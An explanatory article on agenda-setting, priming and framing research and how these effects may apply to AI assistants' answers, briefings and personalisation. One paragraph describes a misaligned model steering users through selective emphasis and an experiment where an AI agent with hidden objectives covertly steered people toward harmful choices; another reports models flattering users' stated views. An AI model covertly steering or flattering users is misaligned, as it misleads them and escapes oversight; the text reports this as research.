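# Agenda-setting, priming and framing in the answers of AI assistants

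## What are agenda-setting, priming and framing?

Agenda-setting, priming and framing are three effects that news coverage can have on its audience. Agenda-setting changes which issues people consider important, priming changes the standards by which they judge leaders and policies, and framing changes how they understand an issue. A journalist can produce any of them without arguing for an opinion or reporting anything false. Communication researchers developed these ideas by studying newspapers and television, mostly from the 1970s to the 1990s. Some have recently begun to apply them to AI assistants, which are conversational systems, built on language models, that answer questions and carry out tasks for users.

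### From persuasion to attention

*Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming* (Scheufele and Tewksbury, 2007) begins the field's history with the "hypodermic needle" and "magic bullet" models of the 1920s and 1930s, which credited the mass media with great and more or less direct power over opinion. Fascism abroad and the wide reach of radio at home then led American social scientists to measure the effects of propaganda, and they found little effect. Paul Lazarsfeld and two colleagues studied how voters made up their minds in a presidential campaign. In *The People's Choice* (1944), they concluded that campaigns mostly reinforced existing attitudes, because people picked out messages that suited them and lived among others who thought alike.

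These results became known as "minimal effects". In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) wrote that the results were good news for democracy but discouraged researchers, many of whom stopped studying persuasion. They also noted that the findings covered only short-term exposure, and that the same message repeated over years might still have a substantial effect.

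In *The World Outside and the Pictures in Our Heads*, the opening chapter of *Public Opinion*, Lippmann (1922) argued that people usually respond to a picture of the world rather than to the world itself. The chapter opens on an island where English, French and German residents lived as friends for six weeks in 1914, unaware that their countries were at war, because the mail steamer came only every sixty days. Lippmann called such a picture a "pseudo-environment" and distinguished it from a lie. Public affairs are too large and distant for anyone to know directly, so everyone needs a simplified model of them. Censorship can distort that model, but so can a reader's lack of time or an editor's need to compress events into very short messages. Lippmann also compared the press to a searchlight beam that brings one episode after another out of the dark.

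In 1963 the political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote, in words that later researchers repeat, that the press may often fail to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". *Agenda-Setting, Priming, and Framing Revisited* (Scheufele, 2000) places this remark at the origin of agenda-setting research. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested the idea on voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and many other researchers followed. After a decade of such studies, Iyengar and colleagues judged that "stunningly" overstated the evidence considerably.

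### Three effects in one town

Suppose a small-town newspaper starts putting burglaries on its front page. Burglaries have not increased, and every report is accurate. The editor has only moved these reports forward from page nine and dropped a running story about the buses. Some weeks later, a pollster asks residents to name the town's most important problem. More of them name crime than before, and fewer name the buses.

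An agenda is a set of issues ranked by salience, which means how prominent an issue is in a text or how important it seems to a person. Agenda-setting is the transfer of salience from a newspaper's agenda to the public's. Researchers usually measure the newspaper's agenda by the placement and amount of coverage, and the public's by asking people which issues matter.

The pollster next asks how well the mayor is doing. The paper has printed nothing about the mayor, but residents who now have crime on their minds judge the mayor by the burglary figures. Two months earlier, they would have thought of the buses. This is priming, which Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder defined in 1987 as "changes in the standards that people use to make political evaluations". The same burglary stories help a mayor who residents already believe has a good record on crime and hurt one who they believe has a bad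 record.

Then the council proposes street cameras. The paper can truthfully present the proposal as protection against burglars or as surveillance of residents. Each description stresses a different consideration, meaning a reason or fact that a person may weigh when forming an opinion, and readers of the two versions may come away with different views of the same plan. This is emphasis framing, a kind of framing in which the communicator stresses some considerations over others. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar object to counting it as framing, arguing that the term has spread until it overlaps with agenda-setting, priming and ordinary persuasion.

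An editor can frame the cameras one way without trying to mislead anyone. Scheufele and Tewksbury describe framing as a tool journalists need because they have to explain complicated subjects to lay readers in limited space.

### Accessibility and applicability

Many scholars attribute these effects to two different psychological mechanisms. One is accessibility, which is how easily something comes to mind. Memory-based theories of judgment hold that people asked for an opinion use what they can retrieve at that moment, not everything they know. Each burglary report leaves a trace that makes crime easier to retrieve next time. This depends on the time and attention the reader gave the subject, and hardly at all on what the report said. On this account, agenda-setting and priming are both accessibility effects. An issue that comes to mind easily seems important, and people also draw on it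 when a pollster asks about the mayor. Psychologists can measure accessibility by timing people's answers, on the reasoning that a slower answer reflects a less accessible thought.

Applicability is whether a consideration seems relevant to the question. Scheufele and Tewksbury give the example of a news story that links tax policy to unemployment. A reader who accepts the link will judge a tax proposal by its likely effect on jobs. That reader may have been thinking about unemployment for months before the story connected it to taxes. Framing is therefore an applicability effect. It probably also demands more of the audience than agenda-setting, for which mere exposure may be enough. A reader has to understand a frame for it to work, and it fails if it relies on a concept that the reader lacks and the story does not supply.

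The distinction matters most for how long an effect should last. An issue becomes less accessible as other issues enter the news and compete for attention, but a belief that cameras are a question of liberty should persist until the reader meets information against it. If the burglary stories stop, people in the town would probably see crime as less important fairly soon, but continue to argue about the cameras in the terms they first heard.

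In practice the mechanisms overlap. People are more likely to use a relevant consideration if it is also accessible, and they rarely use an irrelevant one however accessible it is. McCombs has argued for a single theory that treats framing as "second-level agenda-setting", in which coverage makes certain attributes of an issue salient, just as it makes the issue itself salient. Scheufele disagrees, citing experiments in which Thomas Nelson and colleagues timed people's responses. They found that accessibility played only a minor role in framing effects and that the importance people attached to a consideration explained much more.

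Another objection to accessibility itself comes from "online" theories of judgment, which hold that people adjust a running score as information reaches them and then forget the information. If residents form their opinion of the mayor this way, what they can recall on the day of the poll should matter less than the memory-based account implies. Scheufele does not resolve this dispute, though he cites several findings that support the memory-based account.

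### Attitudes as weighted sums

Psychologists have a simple formula, the expectancy-value model, that shows how emphasis can change an opinion while every belief behind it stays the same. It treats an attitude as the sum of a person's evaluations of the thing in question, each multiplied by a weight:

$$A = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is how good or bad the thing seems on consideration $i$, and $w_i$ is how much that consideration counts. The weights are zero or more and add up to 1.

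Suppose a resident rates the cameras +2 on security and −3 on liberty. With equal weights, the resident's attitude is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5, which is mild opposition. After weeks of burglary stories, the weights might shift to 0.7 for security and 0.3 for liberty. The attitude would then be 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−3) = +0.5, which is mild support, even though neither rating has changed. The resident switches from opposition to support when security's weight passes 0.6.

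Ordinary persuasion would change the evaluations. If an advocate convinced the resident that the cameras hardly threaten liberty, so that −3 became −1, the result with equal weights would also be +0.5. A pollster who asked only whether people were for or against the cameras could not tell the two cases apart. Researchers would also have to ask what people believe about the cameras and how much each consideration matters to them.

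The formula also implies a limit on the effect of emphasis. Because the weights add up to 1, the attitude always lies between the lowest and highest evaluations, so emphasis could in principle move the resident above anywhere from −3 to +2. Someone who rates the cameras +1 on liberty and +2 on security will favour them under any weighting, so the people most open to this kind of influence are those who see both advantages and drawbacks. The model is an idealisation, since people don't hold their evaluations as exact numbers. It also takes the weights as given, and accessibility and applicability are attempts to explain them.

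### The hypothesis about AI assistants

The same applies if the resident skips the newspaper and asks an AI assistant whether the town should install cameras. The assistant could give four accurate sentences on burglary and one on privacy. This answer would pass both a fact-check and a check that both sides appear. If many users got the same proportions, the assistant could be steering them, which means consistently pushing their beliefs in one direction, whether or not anyone intends it.

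Assistants do emphasize some arguments more than others. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) put 28 contested questions to eight models and compared the answers with a balanced list of arguments for and against. All eight gave more prominence to socially libertarian and economically left-wing arguments than to the opposing ones. This was true of which arguments appeared, which remained in very short answers, and how many words each received, although one model's economic lean on the first measure was no larger than the slight tilt in the list itself. The researchers did not test the other half of the hypothesis, that the imbalance affects readers.

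The selection could come from training. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked models for the best solution to the climate crisis and compared answers from before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times higher for large post-trained models than for small models without post-training. Alternative economic systems and social or political approaches became rarer. The researchers link this pattern to agenda-setting, though it could arise without any developer wanting fewer answers about economic reform. But the prompts asked for a single sentence, which has room for one or two solutions at most, so longer answers may well be less narrow.

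The company or government that deploys an assistant, called its operator, could also choose what the assistant emphasizes. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about regulation. Hidden instructions, or software that adjusts word probabilities as the model writes, could make it emphasize either consumer protection or compliance costs without saying anything false. The paper documents no real case, but it proves that outsiders who see only the answers cannot work out where a slant comes from, because a different model with no such adjustment could produce exactly the same answers.

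The remaining possibility is a misaligned model, one with aims that its developers did not intend. Selective emphasis would suit such a model because each answer could pass a check for errors. The evidence is indirect. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an experiment in which an AI agent with hidden objectives covertly steered people toward harmful options, and they made worse decisions than people who had a neutral agent. The result makes such influence plausible, but the experimenters supplied the objectives, so it leaves open whether a model would develop such aims on its own.

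There is also evidence on the sceptical side. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, had people in the UK research political topics with a chatbot or a search engine. Accurate knowledge rose equally in both groups. Political views moved somewhat in a progressive direction, again about equally, and GPT-4o instructed to persuade had no more effect than the standard version. The sessions were short, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The comparison with search offers limited reassurance, since search engines also select what people see. The researchers also measured agreement with statements, not which issues people thought important or how they weighed them, so they could have missed agenda-setting and priming.

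### How many people use assistants for news and politics

About 10% of people worldwide use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford, where the institute is based. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Press Gazette notes that use is not rising in the UK or the US.

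The best figure for politics is older and comes from Luettgau and colleagues, who surveyed 2,499 eligible voters just after the UK general election of July 2024. They found that 13% of these voters, or 32% of those who used chatbots, had asked a chatbot about current affairs or political issues before the vote. Television was named as a source of political information by 54%, and chatbots by 9%.

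In the Reuters Institute data, 42% of people who get news from chatbots ask follow-up questions about it, 34% ask for summaries and 33% ask whether a news source is reliable. Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Across 27 markets, 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents say they often or always click through from a chatbot to the original story. That is a little under half of those who use chatbots for news, and the rest mostly see the news as the assistant has selected it.

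## Does news coverage decide which issues people think matter?

News coverage influences which issues people think matter, but it is not the only influence. In many countries, researchers have found that the issues the news covers most tend to be the ones the public considers most important. Showing that coverage causes this match is harder, because journalists and their audiences live through the same events and respond to each other.

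### The Chapel Hill study

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw were the first to directly compare news coverage with voters' priorities, during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill who were undecided and so likely to be open to campaign news. They asked which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also analysed the political news these voters could see. Weiss (2009), in *Agenda-Setting Theory*, lists four local newspapers, *The New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek* and the evening news on NBC and CBS. McCombs and Shaw measured emphasis by the space, time and prominence each issue received.

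The comparison covered five broad issues: foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights. The correlation between media emphasis and voters' judgments was about +0.97, where +1 is a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw cautiously concluded that the media "may well determine the important issues" of a campaign.

Later researchers usually compare two agendas with a rank correlation:

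$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of issues and $d_i$ is the difference between issue $i$'s places on the two lists. With so few issues, $\rho$ is coarse. If two lists of five are identical except that two neighbouring issues are swapped, $\rho$ is 0.9, and if the first and last are swapped instead, it is −0.6. Five issues can be ordered in 120 ways, and five of those orders score 0.9 or more against any given list, so a match that close would occur by chance about once in 24 tries.

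A bigger difficulty than luck is that the coverage may not have caused voters' priorities. Editors might have been following their readers, since ratings and market research tell news organizations what audiences want. Editors and readers might also both have been responding to events. With a war in Vietnam and riots in American cities, voters in 1968 might have ranked foreign policy and law and order highly whatever the papers printed. Or journalists and voters could both have taken their issues from the candidates' speeches. A single comparison in one town cannot separate these explanations.

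The correlation also describes voters as a group, not individual voters. If 40 voters cared only about the war, 30 only about crime and the rest only about taxes, their combined answers could match the media's ranking even though no individual voter ranked the issues that way.

In 1982 Iyengar and colleagues found that scholars still disagreed about whether news coverage shapes public concern or public concern shapes coverage. In their own experiments, television coverage of defence moved it up viewers' rankings of important issues. This shows that coverage can have this effect in a controlled setting, but not how large the effect is in ordinary life.

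### Coverage against reality

Researchers can separate the influence of coverage from that of events by looking for times when the two diverge. G. Ray Funkhouser tried this in *The Issues of the Sixties* (1973) by comparing news magazine coverage of the decade's main issues both with Americans' answers when Gallup asked for the most important problem facing the country and with evidence about the problems themselves. McCombs reports in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* that coverage and opinion correlated at +0.78.

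Coverage followed reality much less closely. Stories about Vietnam, campus unrest and urban riots peaked a year or two before the events did. A companion article, *Trends in Media Coverage of the Issues of the ′60s* (Funkhouser, 1973), concluded that prominent issues had not necessarily deserved the attention when they got it. This counts against the idea that the press and the public were simply watching the same events. But a president or a protest movement could still have drawn the attention of both, and we cannot tell from a correlation over a whole decade whether the press or the public shifted its attention first.

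Time-series studies measure coverage and public concern repeatedly to test which changes first. *Agenda-Setting Research*, by Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, describes Salma Ghanem's study of crime in Texas. Between 1992 and 1994, the share of Texans naming crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third, while the crime rate fell. Over two and a half years, the pattern of newspaper coverage correlated at +0.70 with later public concern about crime.

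A falling crime rate can hardly explain rising worry about crime, and the timing suggests that the newspapers influenced the public. But politicians campaigning on crime may have caused both the coverage and the worry, with the effect showing up first in the papers and later in the polls. To rule that out, researchers would have to control when the stories appear.

### A randomized field experiment

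King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, persuaded news outlets to give them that control. The project took nearly five years of negotiation and involved 48 outlets, most of them small. Of these, 33 took part in the main experiments.

For each experiment, the researchers chose one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs. A group of two to five outlets then agreed on a specific subject within it and wrote roughly one article each. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news on the subject, and flipped a coin to decide which week the articles would run. The outlets carried on as usual in the other week. The coin flip made surprise events equally likely to fall in either week, and meant that readers' existing interests could not determine when the articles ran. The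 researchers ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016.

On average, the outlets published 10.66 articles in the policy area during publication weeks and 7.72 in comparison weeks. On the first day, Twitter posts about the policy area rose by 19.4% and the number of distinct authors rose by 23.9%. King and colleagues estimate that the articles produced 13,166 additional posts over the week, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's volume or 10.4% of a normal week's. The effect had faded to about zero by the sixth day. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally, as did men and women.

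The balance of opinion in the posts also shifted by about 2.3 percentage points toward the position the articles took. Both supporters and opponents of that position posted more, but supporters' posts increased more. The evidence for this shift is weaker than the evidence for the rise in the number of posts, because the shift was statistically significant only when the researchers combined five or six days. The shift also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, since people who already agreed with the articles may just have posted more.

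I'd put more weight on the existence of the main effect than on its size.

King and colleagues kept adding experiments until the results reached significance, and they note that a rough confidence interval would run from about zero to about twice each estimate. The participating outlets included *The Nation*, *The Progressive* and *Ms. Magazine*, and the method favoured quiet weeks. Larger outlets may have larger effects. After one *New York Times* story on fracking and drinking water, discussion of water quality rose by more than 300% in a day, although nobody had randomized the story's timing. The experiments measured what people posted, and a person can post about immigration without ranking it higher among the country's problems.

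Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, later ran experiments with the German news portal Focus Online on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. The researchers randomly assigned the participants in each experiment, between about 3,300 and 4,300 people, to true or false news. The type of news had a large effect on what people believed about the facts, such as whether crime was falling, but approximately zero effect on their political attitudes and policy preferences, at least in the short term. The researchers varied the accuracy of stories and not the amount of coverage, so they did not test agenda-setting. Their results do suggest that people can learn from the news without changing their politics.

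### What the average correlations show

McCombs counts more than 300 published agenda-setting studies and reports that the vast majority of comparisons give correlations of +0.50 or higher. In meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, Wayne Wanta and Salma Ghanem (2007) found a mean correlation of +0.53 across 90 studies, and Yunjuan Luo and colleagues (2019) found a mean of about +0.49 across 67.

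These averages are well below the Chapel Hill figure, but they show that the match recurs across countries, decades and kinds of media. They are much weaker evidence about cause. If events drive both coverage and concern in most of the studies, averaging the results does not remove that bias. Journals may also be more likely to publish strong correlations than weak ones, which would push the average up.

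The individual numbers are not always comparable either. Researchers in Pamplona, Spain, compared local news in 1995 with residents' ranking of six issues. McCombs gives the correlation with the city's leading newspaper as +0.90, while Weaver and colleagues give +0.73 for what appears to be the same comparison. Two standard formulas for rank correlation, applied to the same data, would produce a gap of about that size.

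### When the effect is stronger or weaker

McCombs explains much of the variation between people by their need for orientation, meaning their wish to understand a situation that matters to them. It has two parts. If a topic seems irrelevant to someone, the need is low. If it seems relevant but the person already feels well informed, the need is moderate. It is high when the topic is relevant and the person is uncertain about it, as a voter might be when facing unfamiliar candidates. The correlations McCombs reports rise with each level:

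| | Low need | Moderate need | High need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with television's agenda | +0.05 | +0.41 | +0.55 |
| Match with newspapers' agenda | +0.29 | +0.59 | +0.68 |
| Frequent users of political news | 54% | 63% | 74% |

The last row complicates the interpretation because people with a high need for orientation also follow more news. Their agendas may match the media's because they see more coverage, give it more weight, or both.

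Direct experience of an issue tends to weaken the effect of news coverage. Shoppers can see for themselves that prices are rising, but most people can follow foreign policy only through the news. Weaver and colleagues find the evidence for agenda-setting strongest on issues that do not directly affect most people's lives, such as foreign policy and government scandal.

McCombs's main example of agenda-setting failing is the scandal over President Clinton's relationship with Monica Lewinsky. American media covered it at enormous length, but most of the public refused to treat it as relevant to how well Clinton governed. People with no first-hand experience of an issue depend on the news for information about it, but they still judge for themselves whether it is important.

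Repetition appears to strengthen the effect. McCombs argues that people learn an issue's importance from cues such as headlines and lead stories, repeated day after day. In Buenos Aires, the correlation between the public's agenda and that of five newspapers rose from +0.43 in September 1997 to +0.80 in October, as legislative elections approached. In the experiments by King and colleagues, the effect faded, which also suggests that an issue needs continued coverage to stay prominent. Several outlets always published together in those experiments, so the results cannot show what one outlet would achieve alone. The researchers chose this design to imitate normal journalism, in which outlets often pursue the same stories, partly because they influence one another.

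Weiss notes that people are also less likely to adopt a source's agenda if they find the source unreliable or disagree with its news values. Differences between countries are consistent with this. *Study shows how media's influence on public opinion varies by country* (2018), from the University of Kansas, describes an analysis of 16 countries in which Hong Tien Vu and colleagues linked the strength of agenda-setting to media freedom and economic development, as well as to people's age, education and ideology.

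### From issues to attributes

Second-level agenda-setting, the transfer of attributes, applies to people as well as issues. If a newspaper mentions a candidate's experience every day and their economic plans once a month, readers may come to describe the candidate mainly by their experience. Researchers test this in much the same way as the first level, but they rank attributes instead of issues.

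In early 1976, *Newsweek* published sketches of 11 contenders for the Democratic presidential nomination. Researchers compared the attributes in those sketches with the way New York Democrats described the contenders. The correlation was 0.64 in mid-February and 0.83 in late March. The increase suggests that voters were learning the media's descriptions, though a candidate's real characteristics could shape both a journalist's sketch and a voter's impression.

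News coverage seems to influence which qualities people associate with a candidate more than how they judge those qualities. In Taipei's 1994 mayoral election, newspapers' emphasis on qualities such as experience and leadership carried over to voters' images of the candidates. Whether voters rated those qualities favourably depended more on their party, age, education and ethnicity than on the news they followed. Television news coverage showed no significant match with voters' images of the candidates, which McCombs attributes to voters knowing that the government and ruling party controlled the stations.

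The attributes in a story can also change how important the whole issue seems. In Texas, stories that presented crime as a threat to the average person correlated with public concern at +0.78, somewhat more strongly than crime coverage in general. In Germany in 1990, the tabloid *Bild* increased its coverage of problems in the former East Germany, but its readers came to consider them less important. Klaus Schoenbach and Holli Semetko, who studied that year's election, attributed this to the paper's very optimistic tone.

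### What the theory assumes about its source

Most of the evidence comes from a media system in which large audiences received much the same news. Zhang (2021) describes the traditional theory as assuming that the news media give the public one shared sense of which issues are important. In Chapel Hill, McCombs and Shaw combined nine news sources into a single agenda and compared it with the combined answers of 100 voters. That comparison makes sense only if the voters had roughly the same news available.

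The theory also relies on repetition, since readers infer an issue's importance from seeing it prominently and often. It assumes that the sender chooses the subject. Editors decide what goes on the front page, and a reader who picks up the paper for the football results still sees the headlines they chose. Audiences have some influence through what they buy and watch, and Zhang argues that the internet allows salience to pass from the public to the media as well.

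## Can an assistant set the agenda when the user asks the question?

An AI assistant can influence which issues its users think about, but it usually has less control over the subject than a newspaper does. Someone who buys a newspaper for the football results still sees the front page, while someone who asks an assistant for them gets only the results. When the user names the issue, salience passes from the user to the answer, whereas agenda-setting theory describes it passing from the media to the audience.

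An assistant's influence on what users consider important is also harder to prove, because the user usually raises the topic. If people who often ask an assistant about crime also rank crime as a major problem, the obvious explanation is that they were already worried about it. In Chapel Hill, by contrast, it was unclear whether the press or the public had taken up the issues first.

Some questions name no issue, and some assistants now write to users who have asked nothing. Even a question with a clear subject doesn't fully determine what the answer covers. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* gives the example of an official who asks a chatbot to summarize a complex policy area. The official has picked the area, but the summary will include some parts of it and omit others.

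### How often users name the issue

Some of the best evidence on how people ask assistants political questions comes from *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* ("Between search engine and conversation partner", 2026), a study by the Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, the media regulator of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. In spring 2026, the researchers asked 2,009 chatbot users to look up a political topic that interested them, using a chatbot built into the questionnaire.

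About 59% of users opened with a single complete question, and another 27% typed search terms such as "Iran Krieg" (Iran war). More than half of the opening messages referred to a specific event, so most users brought a subject with them, and many had probably taken it from the news. The Iran war had broken out a few weeks earlier, and the researchers think it strongly influenced what people asked. News coverage can therefore set the agenda for a conversation with an assistant, and the assistant then prolongs attention to an issue the user already considers important.

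A few users made open requests, which left the choice of issue to the chatbot. They wrote messages such as "Current news please" or asked for the day's most important political topics. The researchers didn't count open requests, because they sorted messages by length and grammatical form, not by whether they named an issue. Commands made up about 4% of opening messages, but some of those may have named an issue, and users can also phrase an open request as a question. Users were told to look up a topic, which probably discouraged open requests. Open requests seem to be a minority of political requests, but it is hard to be more exact.

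Questions such as "What is this election about?" may matter more than you would expect from their number. People who ask them probably have a high need for orientation, and the priorities of such people match the media's most closely.

### Open questions and lists

Suppose a newcomer to the town asks an assistant what the council election is about. The answer might start with three sentences on housing, followed by one on buses and one on crime. The newcomer didn't already have a ranking of the issues, so this one comes from the assistant. The order of the issues and the length given to each suggest how important they are, much as the size of a headline does.

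*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) tested questions of this kind in the weeks before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. The researchers used automated browsers in five European countries and 15 US counties to query four search engines, and put similar questions to ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so the results are out of date, but the method still applies.

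One of the American questions was "What issues should I care the most about during American elections?" The assistants rarely named a party or politician in their American answers, and they refused some questions across the two elections, but they always answered the questions about issues. Any safeguards the companies had built around candidates seem not to have covered the choice of issues.

To look for a slant, the researchers used surveys to sort issues by whether they mattered more to Republican or Democratic voters. Google strongly favoured Republican voters' issues, which made up 83% of the total, or 62% without the economy. ChatGPT also leaned toward Republican voters' issues by number of mentions, but its answers were close to proportionate when the researchers compared them with how important the whole population considered each issue. Compared with news coverage, ChatGPT's answers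 gave less attention to issues somewhat more important to Republicans and to issues much more important to Democrats.

So the same answers can look slanted or fair depending on the standard, as the European results also show. ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more often than polls or past election results would predict, but not more often than the press did. Google's results mentioned it more than all three standards would predict, and its share of mentions there was 17 percentage points above its share of news coverage.

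The evidence covers only 205 assistant answers, compared with more than 4,300 pages of search results. The researchers also counted mentions without recording whether they were favourable. This matters less for agenda-setting than for persuasion, because critical coverage can also make a party or issue salient.

The study does not test whether the order of an assistant's list has an effect. An effect is plausible, because people mostly click the first few search results. Damião and colleagues cite experiments in which biased search rankings shifted the voting intentions of up to 20% of undecided voters. But readers will probably see all of a short list in an assistant's answer, so order may matter less there than on a page of links.

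### Suggested next questions

Assistants often end an answer by offering to continue, for example with a comparison of the parties on housing. A user who replies "yes" has let the assistant choose the next subject. The offer resembles a headline next to the story the reader came for, except that the user has to accept it before reading more.

In the German study's open task, 56% of first follow-up messages went deeper into the subject, but only 14% of third follow-ups did. By then users were writing more comments and short replies such as "yes" or "thanks". Explicit disagreement with the chatbot stayed below 7% throughout. The researchers interpret the short replies as a sign that conversations were ending. Some could also have been users accepting an offer from the chatbot, but the study did not count these separately. If so, users were most likely to follow the assistant's suggestions once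 they had run out of their own questions.

### The Norwegian election of 2025

In a 2026 study, Stefan Geiß of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology recorded how much emphasis chatbot answers gave to different issues, candidates and parties during an election campaign, and compared this with search engines and news websites. Some of his queries to the chatbots were conventional, while others included personal information such as an occupation or an ideology.

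With conventional queries, chatbots, search engines and news sites emphasized very similar issues and candidates. They differed mainly in their coverage of parties. News media concentrated on the larger ones, while chatbots gave all the major parties roughly similar attention. Whether that is fairer depends on the standard. Equal attention helps a voter compare the options, but a voter learns more about who is likely to govern from coverage in proportion to party size.

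The similarity suggests that assistants add little to the agenda when people ask ordinary questions. They may still influence someone who never reads the news, who could adopt the media's priorities from an assistant's answers. Why the agendas match depends on where assistants get their priorities, which is a separate question.

The result was different when a query mentioned the user's occupation or ideology. The chatbots then shifted significantly toward issues and parties specific to that query. A nurse might hear mostly about hospital staffing and the parties that campaign on it, and a fisherman about fishing quotas. The chatbot inferred from their occupations what should matter to them, although neither had asked about those issues by name.

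Geiß suggests that this could start self-reinforcing spirals of partisan selectivity. In such a spiral, a user who mentions an ideology gets issues that suit it, asks more about those issues, and so gives the chatbot further evidence of the same leaning. Geiß does not claim that this had already happened to Norwegian voters.

His small survey of voters suggests that chatbots had little impact on the campaign. Few voters used them, and those who did mostly wrote conventional prompts, which would have led to much the same agenda as the news. This conclusion might not hold if more voters used chatbots or wrote less conventional prompts.

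The first is how many people use assistants for politics. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a US survey of May 2026 in which 15% of respondents said they were likely to learn about candidates from a chatbot, against 68% for news articles. Use may be higher in Britain. XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers* cites researchers at the London School of Economics who put the share who seek political information from AI there at 20.3%. The surveys asked different questions, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

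The other habit is how people phrase their questions. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports advice to US campaigns to publish material that "starts with a problem", on the assumption that voters start with one when they ask chatbots. If they do, more voters will write questions closer to Geiß's personal queries, and the answers they get will differ more from the news.

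### How a user's wording returns in the answer

A language model writes its answer by continuing the text it has received, so the wording of a question affects the whole answer. Someone who asks why the council wants to spy on residents is treating the cameras as a form of surveillance, and the answer will probably discuss them mainly in those terms. A neighbour who asks how the cameras will stop burglars will probably read about crime. Each user gets an answer that emphasises the attribute they stressed, which is second-level agenda-setting in reverse.

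The Landesanstalt für Medien NRW study cites research showing that chatbots tend to adopt the assumptions in a prompt instead of questioning them. Even a user's choice between "war" and "conflict" can affect how the answer frames its subject.

Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, tested how far models adapt to users' stated opinions. They wrote 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle. They gave each prompt ten times to six models, three of which they ran at two reasoning settings, and collected 14,400 answers. A typical prompt stated a belief, such as that abortion is totally justified, and asked whether it was true. A matching prompt stated the same belief but asked whether the opposite was true. Other prompts openly told the model to support or challenge the user's view.

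Each prompt that states a belief is paired with one that states the opposite, so a model whose answers didn't depend on the user's belief would agree with the user half the time. For instance, a model that always answered that abortion was justified would agree with one user and disagree with the other. Adas and colleagues found that the models systematically adapted their answers to the prompt, even on factual subjects, where the answer should have stayed the same.

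These prompts asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation, so they measured agreement more directly than emphasis. Few people talk to an assistant this way. A model that adopts a user's conclusion probably also stresses the considerations behind it, but the experiment did not establish that.

If wording carries over in this way, an assistant could strengthen an agenda it did not start. It would restate the user's assumption more fully and fluently, and the user may take that as independent support. The user also adds repetition by asking about the same thing again.

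### Unprompted briefings

The objection that the user picks the topic hardly applies when the assistant writes first, as ChatGPT does in Pulse, a feature OpenAI introduced for some paying customers in September 2025. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025) reported that each user would receive five to ten cards a day, with news, research and other updates based on earlier conversations.

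OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse* lists what determined Pulse's topics. Pulse drew on the assistant's memories of the user, the user's ratings and requests, and connected apps such as email if the user allowed it. It also drew on news and trends, including material related to what the user had explored before, to balance personalization and discovery. A newspaper editor similarly balances what readers want with what they did not know they wanted, but Pulse's software did this separately for each reader.

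OpenAI has since announced Pulse's retirement and directed users to scheduled tasks, which *I asked ChatGPT to brief me every morning* (Schwartz, 2026) reviewed as a new feature in June. A user now has to ask for a daily briefing, but only once. OpenAI proposes a request for daily suggestions that the user might find useful or interesting, based on past chats and emails. This request names no subject, so it is in effect an open question that the assistant answers again each morning.

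Google has a similar product, Daily Brief, which it made free to American users in September 2026, according to Li (2026) in *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*. Daily Brief uses Gmail, Google Calendar, other connected apps and past chats to list a user's tasks and priorities, beginning with a section called "Top of mind".

There is a commercial reason to expect more such products. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, argues that people who can ask an assistant anything often don't know what to ask, and soon stop using it. Messages from the assistant solve this problem. Siegler, an investor who is enthusiastic about the new assistants, reports that Meta's Muse was still at the top of Apple's App Store six weeks after launch. Muse has a feed of suggestions and nudges users about particular matters. Siegler adds that users are likely to switch an assistant off if it writes too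 often or seems to know too much about them, so its maker has a reason to show restraint.

So far these briefings mostly cover errands, deadlines and travel, which makes the agenda they set more private than political. But a daily ranked list of what matters has the prominence and repetition that agenda-setting seems to require. If such a product added public affairs, it would be closer to a newspaper's front page than anything else an assistant does. No good evidence yet shows whether it would change what users consider important for the country.

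### One agenda or many

An assistant with millions of users could give all of them the same list of issues, or a different list to each. If everyone got the same five issues, any two users would have all five in common. If the assistant drew five at random for each user from a pool of 20, two users would share 5 × 5 / 20 = 1.25 issues on average. Giving everyone the same list would give one system great influence over what a country discusses, while varying the lists would leave people with less to discuss together.

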